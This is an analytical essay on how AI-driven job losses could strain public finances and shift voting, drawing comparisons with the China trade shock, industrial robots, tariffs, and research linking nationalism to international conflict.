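In a hypothetical country, 100 workers each earn $50,000 a year, so total wages are $5 million. A 30% tax on wages raises $1.5 million, which pays for schools, pensions and all other public spending. Each worker who loses their job receives 60% of their former pay, or $30,000 a year.

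| Workers displaced | Wages left to tax | Public spending, including support | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0 million | $1.5 million | 30% |
| 10 | $4.5 million | $1.8 million | 40% |
| 20 | $4.0 million | $2.1 million | 53% |
| 30 | $3.5 million | $2.4 million | 69% |

The people still working would probably not accept the higher rates for long, and each increase would give employers another reason to replace them.

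The country hasn't become poorer, though. When AI displaces 20 workers and does the same work, the $1 million they used to earn goes to their employers, AI companies or customers. At the old tax rate, the government is $900,000 short because it loses $300,000 in tax and spends $600,000 on new support. If the whole $1 million becomes profit, the 21% US federal corporate tax would recover $210,000. Covering the full shortfall would take a 90% tax. If AI also raised output enough to add another $1 million in profit, a 45% tax would be enough. Whether a government can afford compensation therefore depends on how much AI adds to output and whether the profits arise somewhere it can tax them.

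Several proposals would move taxation away from wages:

- **Taxing capital more like labor.** The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at roughly 25% to 34%, but equipment and software at only about 5%. Closing that gap would raise money and remove a subsidy for replacing people, though companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move themselves.
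- **A robot tax or a tax on AI use.** Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that companies should pay tax on robots that take over human work, and Bernie Sanders has called for something similar. Deciding which software replaces a worker and which helps one would be difficult. A "token tax" avoids the problem by charging for the amount of text an AI system processes, but it would also tax uses that displace nobody.
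- **Shared ownership.** In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares each year to a national fund, with a similar tax on land. The fund would pay out money and shares to every adult. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

Shared ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on wages, and they might find receiving a dividend less demeaning than claiming benefits. But it builds up slowly: at 2.5% a year, the public would own about 22% of the companies after ten years. A government that waited for mass layoffs before starting would therefore have little to pay the first people who lost their jobs.

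## How far the past evidence extends to rapid AI displacement

How much support governments will need to give displaced workers, and how people will vote if that support falls short, depends on how closely AI resembles the job shocks researchers have measured. Chinese imports and industrial robots mostly displaced factory workers, over a decade or more. AI could displace more people faster, and many of them would be office workers with degrees.

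### Six differences

The table compares the three shocks in the United States. The figures on who is exposed to imports and AI come from *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) estimates how many jobs were lost to imports, and *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* (Brown) reports a similar estimate for robots. The projection of AI job losses comes from *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University. The last column is a judgment, since nobody has yet observed a large AI shock.

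| | Chinese imports | Industrial robots | AI | Likely effect on the political reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.0–2.4 million jobs lost in 12 years | About 400,000 jobs lost since the early 1990s | 9.3 million jobs at risk within 2 to 5 years | Stronger, if the projection is right |
| Workers affected | 5% highly exposed | Mainly manual workers in manufacturing | Under 1% to 27% highly exposed | Anything from negligible to much stronger |
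| Education and engagement | Most had not gone beyond high school | Mostly people without degrees | Mostly graduates | Different: better organized, possibly further left |
| Location | Ten worst-hit areas had 5.8 times the average exposure | Detroit, the industrial Midwest, parts of Texas | Ten most exposed areas have 1.2 times the average | Weaker in any one place, but wider |
| Visibility of the cause | High: a closed plant and a foreign rival | Low | Jobs go quietly, but everyone has heard of AI | Different: less blame for foreigners, at least in the US |
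| Who gains | Chinese exporters and American shoppers | Firms that install robots | AI companies, investors and employers | More resentment, fewer allies in business |

Imports from China eliminated an average of 170,000 to 200,000 jobs a year in the United States. If the 9.3 million jobs in Digital Planet's estimate disappeared over five years, the pace would be about ten times that. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, because the one for imports subtracts jobs gained elsewhere, while Digital Planet's leaves out any jobs that AI creates. Digital Planet's estimate also ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Companies have so far attributed only about 60,000 layoffs a year to AI.

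A faster shock would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Workforces tend to adjust more through turnover than through retraining, as they did in the West German counties Schöll and Kurer studied, and turnover takes decades. A five-year shock would mostly affect people in mid-career.

EIG counted about 6 million Americans in the industries most exposed to China and found that 82% of workers had no direct exposure. For AI, it counted occupations in which the technology could at least halve the time needed for a large share of tasks. These occupations employ under 1% of workers if the share is set at 90% of tasks, and 27% if it is set at half. A shock to a quarter of the workforce could change far more votes, but EIG points out that national policy would also work better against it. Lower interest rates, for example, help when demand is weak everywhere but do little for a single furniture-making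 town.

EIG also finds the background of AI-exposed workers reassuring. In its broadest AI-exposed group, 18% have an advanced degree, compared with 6% of the workers most exposed to Chinese imports. The best-paid third of workers in industries hit by imports lost almost no earnings over the next 16 years, while low-paid workers lost more than a year's pay. But this past resilience is a weaker guide to AI displacement than EIG suggests, because those well-paid workers could move to industries that Chinese imports had not affected. An analyst displaced by AI will mostly be applying for other analytical jobs, where AI is also displacing workers.

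Educated workers may also be harder for politicians to ignore. In the Financial Times article *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, a dean at Tufts argues that displaced factory workers lacked professional networks and media skills, whereas a laid-off journalist or marketing analyst could turn a grievance into a campaign. GZERO Media's *How AI will roil politics even if it creates more jobs* raises the possibility of an Occupy Wall Street movement led by people from Wall Street. These arguments are speculative but reasonable. But losing work can also make people withdraw from politics, as it did in Marienthal.

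Whether these workers would turn left is less certain. In western Europe, the political scientist Ranjit Lall found that people in occupations more exposed to AI supported redistribution, the left and the populist right less, and the mainstream right more. Many of them earn well and would pay for redistribution, so the pattern might not hold after large layoffs.

AI job losses are less evenly spread on Digital Planet's map than AI exposure is on EIG's. Digital Planet projects that Washington, DC, will lose 11.3% of its jobs, nearly twice the national figure of about 6%, and ranks university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor among the 25 cities at highest risk. Even so, the projected losses are much less concentrated than those from the import shock, which fell mainly on a few manufacturing towns.

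The places most exposed to AI also vote differently. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, found that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in 2024. They attribute this to where office jobs are, not to any effect of AI on votes. A leftward shift in Manhattan would not change who wins New York, but primary voters there could replace moderate Democrats with left-wing ones, adding to polarization. Arizona and Georgia are swing states and among the 15 most exposed, so AI layoffs there could decide a presidential election.

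Job losses spread across a country are easy to overlook. The economist David Autor notes that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a clerical shock. "There is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear," he says in Gardels's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*. But office computers never became a political target, while AI companies and their bosses are famous. If people know that workers were replaced by software, nationalists may gain less from the losses, as the layoff experiment by Baccini and colleagues suggested.

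That reasoning works best in the United States. In Germany or Brazil, the leading AI companies are foreign, mostly American. A German accountant who loses work to AI and blames those companies is blaming foreigners, and a politician who promises to shut the companies out is offering economic nationalism.

Chinese competition hurt American manufacturers along with their employees, so owners and unions could lobby for tariffs together. Most employers will welcome AI, because it lets them produce the same output with fewer people. When the payments company Block announced an AI-driven restructuring that would lay off about 40% of its staff, its share price rose by about 20%, according to Digital Planet. Displaced workers would have an obvious target but few business allies. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) adds that AI's need for capital has given technology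 companies more reason to try to capture their regulators. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

### Why estimates of exposure disagree

EIG's count depends on ratings from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and co-authors asked human reviewers and the AI model GPT-4 which work tasks a language model could speed up. In GPT-4's ratings, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, ½ if the saving would require additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise.

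That half point greatly affects the result. Suppose a chatbot could speed up 20% of an occupation's work directly and another 50% with extra software. The occupation scores 0.20 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.45, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so none of its workers count as exposed. If the weight is ¾ instead of ½, the score is 0.575 and all of them count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the number of exposed American workers under different weights.

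| Credit for tasks that need extra software or vision | Exposed workers, 2023 ratings | Exposed workers, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| ½ | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The new ratings come from seven newer AI models, which received news and research about each task. Mouchel and colleagues then weighted the models to match how people use Anthropic's Claude. In the first row, more workers count as exposed under the new ratings than under the old ones, and in the other two rows, fewer do. No data can settle which row is right, because the choice depends on how much to count software that nobody has built yet. The ratings for some occupations also changed a lot, with court reporters falling from 0.96 to 0.21 and market research analysts rising from 0.50 to 0.89.

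Estimates of job exposure also depend on which AI model rates the tasks. When Michelle Yin and her co-authors gave four models the same tasks and instructions, the share of the average job's tasks that counted as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) used the ratings to estimate AI's effect on employment in American counties. The effect was negative and significant with one model's ratings, but positive and insignificant with another's. The results of an election study that used such ratings could also depend on the choice of model.

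Records of how people use AI avoid the need to ask a model to rate itself, but the results depend on which company's customers they cover. Yin and Ogut's *Who Uses AI?* (2026) found that switching from one platform's records to another's changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. Clerical jobs are a particular problem because several rank high on exposure but low on current use, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*.

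The uncertainty about clerks affects the political forecast as well as the job count. If AI mainly displaces analysts and lawyers, the people who lose work will be urban graduates. If it mainly displaces clerks, many will have no degree and live in towns across the political spectrum. Mouchel and colleagues found that the best-paid fifth of workers were between 2.8 and 4.9 times as exposed as the worst-paid fifth under every set of ratings they compared. We can therefore be fairly confident that exposure rises with pay, but not about how many people are exposed.

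### What comparisons between regions miss

Even a perfect measure of exposure would leave a gap in the evidence. Most studies of imports and robots compare places, and the change in a place's vote has two parts:

> change in the vote = change shared by the whole country + (effect of each unit of exposure) × (the place's exposure)

Comparing regions reveals only the second part, the change that depends on local exposure. The table shows three hypothetical countries, each with two regions whose exposures are 1 and 5. Each unit of exposure adds half a point to the nationalist vote, and the countries differ only in the shared change.

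| Shared change | Less exposed region | More exposed region | Gap between them | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +2.5 | 2 | +1.5 |
| +4, because layoffs elsewhere frighten everyone | +4.5 | +6.5 | 2 | +5.5 |
| −1, because cheaper goods please everyone | −0.5 | +1.5 | 2 | +0.5 |

A researcher would report the same 2-point gap in all three countries, although nationalists gained eleven times as much in the second as in the third. Economists call this the *missing intercept* problem, and Moll's *The Missing Intercept Problem* lists the China shock as one example.

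Comparing places that got robots with places that got none can give a misleading estimate of the national effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points in the places that got the robots, relative to those that didn't, or about six jobs per robot. But robots also made goods cheaper and raised profits, which created work elsewhere. Including these benefits, the national loss was 0.2 points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, roughly half the local estimate. A similar comparison of votes could either overstate or understate the national effect.

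*When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) explains that estimates of a shared effect become more precise only with more periods of time, not more places. A study of US presidential elections can draw on more than 3,000 counties, but it gains a new period only once every four years.

AI exposure is spread evenly across areas, so its political effects would be especially hard to detect by comparing regions. Suppose each unit of exposure again adds half a point to the nationalist vote, and the average area has an import exposure of 1 and an AI exposure of 10. In EIG's data, the worst-hit areas have 5.8 times the average exposure to imports and 1.2 times the average exposure to AI. Imports would then add 0.5 points in the average area and 2.9 in the worst-hit areas, a gap of 2.4 points. AI would add 5 points in the average area and 6 in the worst-hit areas, a gap of 1 point. A regional study measures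 this gap, so it would find a smaller effect for AI even though AI moved ten times as many votes as imports in the average area.

### Scaling up a voting estimate

Estimates from national elections include the shared effect but rely on few elections. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andrew Hall cites an estimate that the sitting president's party loses about one point of the vote when unemployment rises by one percentage point. American unemployment is now about 4%. The table extends the estimate to much higher rates under three assumptions.

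- The response is linear, so each further point of unemployment costs one point of the vote.
- The response levels off, because most voters never change parties. The loss is 6 × rise ÷ (5 + rise), which can never reach 6 points.
- The response jumps. It is linear at first, but once unemployment has risen by 2 points, voters blame AI and the government loses an extra 5 points.

| Unemployment rate | Rise | Vote loss if linear | If it levels off | If it jumps |
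|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 6% | 2 points | 2 | 1.7 | 7 |
| 10% | 6 points | 6 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 20% | 16 points | 16 | 4.6 | 21 |

The ceiling and the size of the jump are invented. Evidence from a small shock can't show which of the three assumptions is right, because they all fit the original estimate equally well. But at 20% unemployment, their predictions range from an ordinary defeat for the governing party to its destruction.

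As job losses grow, the political response could level off, jump or rise linearly, and there are reasons to expect each. Hall notes that the link between the economy and votes has weakened as Americans have become more partisan, which favors leveling off. Political reactions are stronger after financial crises than after equally deep recessions, which suggests that blame can produce a jump. The response to the Great Depression looks roughly linear. Between 1928 and 1932, US unemployment rose from about 4% to about 24%, and the Republican share of the presidential vote fell from 58% to 40%. But output was collapsing too, and one election isn't enough to establish the pattern.

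The estimate also measures how much voters punish whoever governs, not how much they support nationalism. If AI raised unemployment before the 2028 election, the most direct effect would be to hurt the Republicans, who hold the presidency and are the more nationalist party.

### Mass unemployment in a booming economy

The bottom two rows of the table match a May 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has called such fears a "hoax." Sam Altman of OpenAI accepts that AI is displacing some workers but says some companies overstate its role.

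Most economists expect much lower unemployment than Amodei's figures. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that Hall describes, they predicted a rate of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. EIG adds that replacing millions of workers would take an enormous amount of computing hardware, which takes time to build. Unemployment has also fallen slightly in 2026. That doesn't refute Amodei, because his five years run until 2030 and unemployment can rise quickly, as it did in the Great Recession, when it rose by about five points in two years. Economists were also slow to see how much damage Chinese imports would do. The share of adults in the labor force may be a better measure to watch than unemployment, since the economists expected it to fall more clearly in the rapid scenario.

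Hall predicts that if Amodei turned out to be right, output and fortunes would grow while people lost their jobs, and voters would be angry at being shut out of the boom. He calls this the politics of jobless prosperity. In a recession, by contrast, most people suffer together, and he thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the rich as well. The closest precedent for jobless prosperity is the Industrial Revolution, when political institutions adapted only after most of a century of protest and new parties.

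He expects a real backlash once unemployment has risen by two points and the public blames AI. Many people who still had jobs would join it, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. Voters would demand bans on AI in some industries and far higher taxes than AI companies have proposed.

Hall admits that the two-point trigger is arbitrary. The voting estimate behind it also comes from periods when unemployment rose as growth slowed. If AI layoffs came during a boom, the boom might win back some of the votes the government lost over them. Growth would also create demand for other kinds of work and give the government more to redistribute, if it could tax the gains. In May 2026, Hall argued that no backlash had begun, partly because almost nobody named AI as the country's most important problem. Yet the local votes against data centers came only six months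 later, with unemployment still low. He thinks people oppose data centers partly because they don't want one nearby, but organized resistance evidently began without mass layoffs.

### Which party would turn against AI

Hall expects the president's party to suffer but does not predict what either party would stand for. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, predicts that Democrats will campaign against AI and big technology companies over jobs, while Republicans will defend AI by pointing to growth and new manual work.

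Democrats who already attack large corporations can easily attack AI companies too. Republicans would find it harder, because they are in power while AI spreads, and opposing it would split their alliance with technology executives and donors. The workers most exposed are also young, urban and disproportionately Democratic. Republicans could tell their own voters that AI replaces office workers in coastal cities and creates jobs for electricians who build data centers.

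The 2026 midterms fit the Democratic half of this forecast. The Republican half looks weaker, since some communities in strongly Republican counties also voted to ban data centers. Leicht is unsure how much Democratic voters' exposure matters, because anxiety about jobs may not match actual losses. The losses could also fall elsewhere. Hall cites the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, who argue that jobs made up of many different tasks are harder to automate completely. So simpler jobs might go first, even if AI is less suited to each task in them. If the Republican Party lost the presidency in 2028, it would also be much freer to attack AI.

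### Too many graduates for too few positions

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, offers a more general reason to worry about educated people who lose out. In *End Times* (2023), he argues that states become unstable when they produce more aspiring elites than there are elite positions. In his account, some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead ordinary people who have their own grievances.

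AI would instead reduce the number of good positions. If 110 ambitious graduates compete for 100 good positions, 10 are disappointed. If AI eliminates 10% of those positions, that number doubles to 20.

In *Ages of Discord* (2016), Turchin multiplies three pressures to get a total: hardship among the population, competition within the elite, and the financial weakness of the state. If they rise by 20%, 50% and 10%, the total becomes 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.98 times what it was. AI could raise all three by holding down wages, eliminating professional jobs and reducing revenue from taxes on pay.

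Turchin predicted in 2010 that the United States and western Europe would become less stable over the following decade, and American politics did become less stable. But that forecast was broad enough to come true for many reasons. Researchers also have no agreed way to count surplus elites. They can choose between law degrees, millionaires and candidates for office, so they may find a measure that fits each past crisis.

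The theory may also not describe the people AI displaces. Turchin defines elites as people with power over others or a realistic hope of getting it, and most junior accountants have neither. Frustrated professionals would also need followers, and under the theory they would have few if AI did not displace plumbers and nurses and their pay kept rising. The hardship term would then stay low, and so would the total, because the terms are multiplied.

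## From economic nationalism to a harder foreign policy

Angry voters affect other countries only if they change what their own government does. The China shock is a good place to look for such changes, because members of Congress voted on trade and on China throughout it, and in 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs in the name of the workers it had hurt. Whether policies like these make armed conflict more likely is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes from very different sources, including research on soccer.

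### How lost factory jobs changed votes in Congress

*How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) compares the growth of Chinese import competition in each congressional district with its representative's votes in the House between 1990 and 2010. Representatives of harder-hit districts voted in a more protectionist direction on trade bills, but their votes on all other bills did not change. This contrast makes the result more convincing, because if these districts had been drifting left or right, votes on other subjects should have moved too.

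Job losses changed how members of Congress voted on trade before they changed who was elected. In this study, the shocks had no effect on whether incumbents faced a primary challenge or won reelection, or on which party held the seat. Feigenbaum and Hall conclude that incumbents protected themselves by taking the positions their districts wanted. Consistent with this, the incumbents most at risk changed their trade votes the most. Later research dates the Republican gains in exposed districts to 2010, the last year of this study, so some voters may have been slow to react.

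In *From Tiananmen to outsourcing* (2018), John Kuk, Deborah Seligsohn and Jiakun Jack Zhang found that after 2003, House members from districts hurt by Chinese imports were more likely to vote against China, even after controlling for ideology and party. In the 1990s, when Congress regularly debated whether to keep normal trade terms with China, import competition did not predict who voted against it, and human rights seem to have mattered more. An early version, Kuk, Seligsohn and Zhang (2014), adds that anti-China votes became more common in the 2000s even though political tensions had eased and the two governments were cooperating against terrorism, which makes a security explanation less likely. But controlling for party and ideology can't remove every other difference between districts, so these findings are weaker evidence of cause than the comparison with votes on unrelated bills.

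Chinese imports hurt districts of both parties, but only Republican politicians responded with more anti-China rhetoric, according to the University of Kansas' *Use of ‘China bashing’ rhetoric reveals partisan divide, study finds* (2022). In an article for general readers, Kuk, Seligsohn and Zhang argue that rank-and-file Republicans had spread economic nationalism among their constituents before Donald Trump started a trade war, so he was following his party in Congress more than leading it.

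House members often risked little by voting against China. In 2010, for example, the House voted 348 to 79 to let the government penalize countries that kept their currencies artificially low, but the Senate never took up the bill. Such votes show that lost jobs made legislators more hostile to China over trade, but they are very weak evidence of whether those legislators would support using force.

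### Tariffs that won votes without bringing back jobs

Between 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration raised the average US tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1% to 21.0%, and China raised its average tariff on American goods from 8.0% to 21.8%. The US government paid farmers more than $23 billion to make up for lost exports.

In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) followed employment in 722 local labor markets through 2023 and presidential votes through 2024. As in the import studies, they used a shift-share design, here to measure how much the tariffs protected each place's industries. The table gives the estimated effects in the average place, in percentage points.

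| | Share of people with a job, through 2023 | Trump's share of the two-party vote, 2020 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US import tariffs | +0.07 | +0.81 |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Farm subsidies | +0.003 | +0.04 |

Import tariffs have no statistically detectable effect on jobs but a significant effect on votes. Retaliation reduced employment at first, especially in farming and transport, but the losses had faded by 2023.

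The tariffs failed to create jobs even though they reduced imports from China and raised the sales of protected industries. At least half the increase in sales came from higher prices. Protected industries also raised their spending on machinery much more than their payrolls, so some of the extra production probably came from machines.

Autor and colleagues calculate that without the tariffs' effect on votes, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 but still won the presidency by carrying Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes. Like the earlier calculations for imports and robots, this one leaves out any reaction shared by the whole country. If higher prices annoyed voters everywhere, the tariffs could have reduced Trump's total vote while still helping him most in Wisconsin.

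Tariff protection also went disproportionately to places that already favored Trump. Controls for region, earlier voting and the pandemic reduce the estimate by about a quarter, but it remains significant. Earlier studies found that Republicans lost seats or votes in the 2018 midterms because of retaliation, so the political gain may depend on the election and on how researchers measure the tariffs.

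### Why the policy can outlast its failure

Voters in protected places do not seem to have mistaken the tariffs for an economic success. They were no more likely than other people to say their household income had risen. In a national poll from August 2019, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs and 86% thought it necessary to confront China over trade. But 60% also said American consumers were paying for the tariffs, and 37% said the tariffs hurt the United States more than China.

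People who support a tariff because they expect jobs should turn against it when the jobs don't come, but a politician satisfies those who want to confront a rival as soon as the tariff takes effect. A lack of jobs gives them no reason to want it repealed, and repeal could look like surrender. Opposition from people who lose out is also weak when their votes are unlikely to change who wins. Foreign retaliation against Trump's tariffs fell hardest on farming areas so Republican that the party could lose votes there and still win. Owners of protected businesses had a reason to defend the tariffs, because they received about two thirds of the small local income gains in the first two years. Joe Biden left the tariffs largely in place.

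Autor and colleagues think that voters rewarded the confrontation most in places the China shock had damaged. Trump gained an estimated 1.07 points in places with above-average exposure to the shock and 0.46 points elsewhere. However, the more exposed places also had about 2.3 times as much tariff protection, the same ratio as between the two gains. The extra protection could therefore explain the whole difference in votes, even if voters there responded no more strongly to the same amount of protection.

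Trump raised tariffs much further in his second term. In April 2025 the US rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. China raised its rate on US goods to 125% and restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets in cars and missiles. Both governments cut their tariffs within weeks, and in October they agreed on a one-year truce. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the new tariffs did not authorize them, and the administration turned to other trade laws.

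These tariffs did not save the Republicans in the 2026 midterms, nor did they steadily worsen relations with China. A president who wins votes by confronting a rival can also bargain with it, at least over trade. Congress had spent much of the past decade pressing for new restrictions on China, but by August 2026 it was mostly reacting to a relationship run from the White House (Zhang and Kim, 2026, *A Congress Reacting to an Executive-Led U.S.-China Relationship*). Deb Fischer, a Republican senator from Nebraska, called a trip to China that year "quite successful," according to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine.

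### Whether nationalism leads to the use of force

Nationalism could lead to war in several ways. Schrock-Jacobson (2012), in *The Violent Consequences of the Nation*, argues that when politicians campaign to spread nationalism, they provoke the countries they name as enemies and those countries' allies. Such campaigns also distort a government's judgment of its own and its rivals' strength, and create groups at home that favor war.

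Comparing countries can show whether the more nationalist ones start more wars, but it can't easily show why. If a country has a hostile neighbor, the neighbor may cause both its nationalism and its wars, in which case nationalism adds nothing to the risk of war. The number of wars between states fell in the 19th and 20th centuries, the age of nationalism, as an article on Oxford University Press's blog points out. But many other things changed then too, so nationalism could have raised the risk of war while something else lowered it by more.

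The political scientist Andrew Bertoli used the soccer World Cup to get around the problem. Nationalism surges in many countries when their team plays in it, and sometimes a single goal decides whether a team qualifies. Suppose two countries finish a qualifying group level on points and one goes through on goal difference. That goal has nothing to do with their armies, neighbors or governments. If the countries that barely qualify go on to start more disputes than those that barely miss, the World Cup is the likely reason. This method is called a *regression discontinuity*.

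Bertoli compared 142 countries that barely qualified for the World Cup or barely missed it between 1958 and 2010. The two groups had started similar numbers of militarized disputes beforehand, but afterwards the countries that played started many more than those that didn't. According to Inverse, the effect was about two fifths as large as a revolution's. In a working paper, Bertoli also found the same pattern in regional championships and a bigger effect in authoritarian states (Good Authority's *Playing World Cup Soccer Breeds Nationalistic Aggression* (2013)).

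Playing each other at the World Cup also seems to worsen relations between two countries. According to Dartmouth's *World Cup Contenders Beware* (2018), it made their trade 12% more likely to fall, and 17% more likely where soccer was the most popular sport in both. Opponents were also 56% more likely to act aggressively toward each other. This is a relative increase, so a 1% chance of a confrontation in a given year would rise to 1.56%.

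The design comes about as close as possible to assigning nationalism at random, which makes it hard to argue that nationalism has no effect on aggression. But a World Cup surge in nationalism is a poor guide to the effects of twenty years of industrial decline, because it is short, has an obvious foreign opponent, and doesn't bring a new party to power. Qualifying may also affect a country in ways that have little to do with nationalism, such as giving its leader a popular distraction from other news.

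Most militarized disputes also end without a war. The best-known exception involving soccer is the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, which Dartmouth's *Nationalism from International Sports May Increase International Conflict* (2017) lists among Bertoli's cases. The war followed three bad-tempered qualifying matches, but these worsened an existing quarrel over livelihoods. Honduras had already begun driving Salvadoran migrants off farmland that its own peasants wanted.

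National pride can also reduce conflict within a country. African countries that barely qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations had less conflict over the next six months than countries that barely missed qualifying, apparently because a shared success weakened ethnic divisions. The effect of pride may depend on whether it unites people within a country or turns them against people abroad.

### What populist leaders do in office

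*Right-Wing Populist Leaders, Nationalist Rhetoric, and Dispute Initiation in International Politics* (Joo, Bolte and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether nationalist votes lead to conflict. It presents data on populist leaders worldwide from 1886 to 2014 and finds that right-wing ones were more likely to start militarized disputes, but only in democracies where citizens and civic groups take an active part in politics.

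Brandon Bolte, one of the researchers, explains the exception by arguing that a dictator can threaten foreigners to look strong and then do nothing, while an elected leader has trouble abandoning even a bluff. Elected leaders who promise revenge on foreign enemies mobilize groups that expect results and can punish a retreat at the next election. In survey experiments in India and Japan, this kind of rhetoric raised confidence in the leader across the political spectrum.

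The experiments establish that rhetoric changes attitudes, because participants were randomly assigned to hear it, but they can't show that those attitudes push a government into a dispute. The historical data cover real disputes, but leaders weren't randomly assigned, and voters may choose a belligerent leader because a confrontation is already approaching. Bertoli's larger effect in authoritarian states also doesn't fit well with the idea that democratic pressure leads to conflict. The two studies could both be right, because one measures the effect of a burst of public feeling and the other measures the effect of a type of leader.

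Even among democracies, populists differ in how hard a line they take in international disputes. *Do populists escalate international disputes?* (2024) compares populist governments in Bolivia, India and the Philippines with the non-populist ones before or after them. It covers two disputes per country and draws on 71 interviews with experts. Populists took a harder line only when they both used a dispute heavily to rally supporters at home and kept control of decisions about it. Comparing governments of the same country holds its geography and long-standing disputes constant. However, six disputes are too few to show how often these conditions occur, and a leader may choose to campaign on a dispute because it is already getting worse.

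A leader's nationalist rhetoric can differ sharply from his policy toward a particular rival. Bolte names Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, as an example of aggressive nationalist language. Yet Duterte played down his country's dispute with China in the South China Sea and sought Chinese investment, even though an international tribunal had just ruled in the Philippines' favor.

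So a vote for economic nationalists raises the risk of a dispute mainly where they have a territorial or military quarrel to campaign on, since a factory closure doesn't create a claim to another country's land. Research on borders is consistent with this. States whose dominant ethnic group had relatives living across the border tended to expand, according to an article on Cambridge University Press's blog about a recent book on nationalism.

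### What tariffs contributed to the wars of the 1930s

The 1930s are the usual example of economic collapse leading to war through protectionism, and the order of events seems to fit. The US slump began in 1929, Congress raised tariffs in June 1930, and other countries retaliated. Britain abandoned free trade in 1932 and gave preference to goods from its empire. By early 1933 the value of world trade had fallen by about two thirds. Japan had invaded Manchuria by then, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany started a war in Europe in 1939.

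But much of the collapse in trade came from falling prices and incomes, which would have happened even without new tariffs. For example, raw silk was Japan's largest export to the United States and entered duty-free even after 1930, but American demand fell, prices collapsed, and rural poverty helped discredit Japan's civilian government. The army officers who seized Manchuria in September 1931 wanted its resources and a buffer against the Soviet Union, and they acted before Britain closed its markets.

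Trade barriers mattered more afterwards. In 1933 and 1934 British India and Britain's colonies restricted Japanese textiles, which made it easier for militarists to argue that Japan could rely only on markets it controlled. Quarrels over tariffs and currencies also made it harder for Britain, France and the United States to work together when they needed to.

The idea that tariffs caused the war fits Germany even less well. Adolf Hitler set out his plan to conquer land in eastern Europe years before the Depression, in *Mein Kampf* (1925–26). Closed markets may have made the plan sound more reasonable to Germans who remembered wartime hunger. But by the time Germany invaded Poland, rearmament had replaced mass unemployment with a shortage of workers, so the government was not responding to joblessness. Benito Mussolini, who had ruled Italy since 1922, also wanted an empire before the Depression.

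The United States and Britain also raised tariffs, yet both tried hard to stay out of war. Germany differed in the party that economic collapse helped into power. If its strongest protest party had wanted only tariffs and public works, the same slump would probably not have led to an invasion of Poland. The Depression therefore contributed to the war mainly through its effect on politics. Trade barriers made matters worse but would hardly have caused the war by themselves.

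### Who could become the foreign target for AI job losses

An American furniture worker who lost her job to imports could blame a foreign country and be largely right. An American bookkeeper who loses her job to software from San Francisco has no foreign country to blame unless politicians offer her one. Members of Congress worried about reelection in her district can also support domestic bills, such as taxes on AI companies or limits on data centers. When jobs were lost to imports, almost any bill that helped workers would have hurt a foreign producer.

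One possible target for politicians is office work that companies send abroad. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners, and the Republican senator Bernie Moreno proposed a 25% tax on payments for outsourced services. Earlier research on misplaced blame suggests that such measures could become more popular as AI replaces the same kinds of work. But they would mostly hurt India, and the United States has no territorial or military dispute with India that the resentment could worsen.

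China's AI industry is the more dangerous target, because America and China already disagree about Taiwan and much else. A politician could tell voters that if America slows down, China will build the machines and take the remaining jobs. Radical-right parties already tend to present AI as a source of national strength. But the politician would be asking people who have lost work to AI to support building more of it, so the message would probably appeal more to those who still have jobs.

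Worry about AI could also give the United States and China something to cooperate on. Responsible Statecraft reports that Bernie Sanders and Democratic Representative Ro Khanna have pushed for working with China on matters such as AI regulation. Most Democratic leaders still favor a harder line.

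## Whether leaders in trouble at home start conflicts abroad

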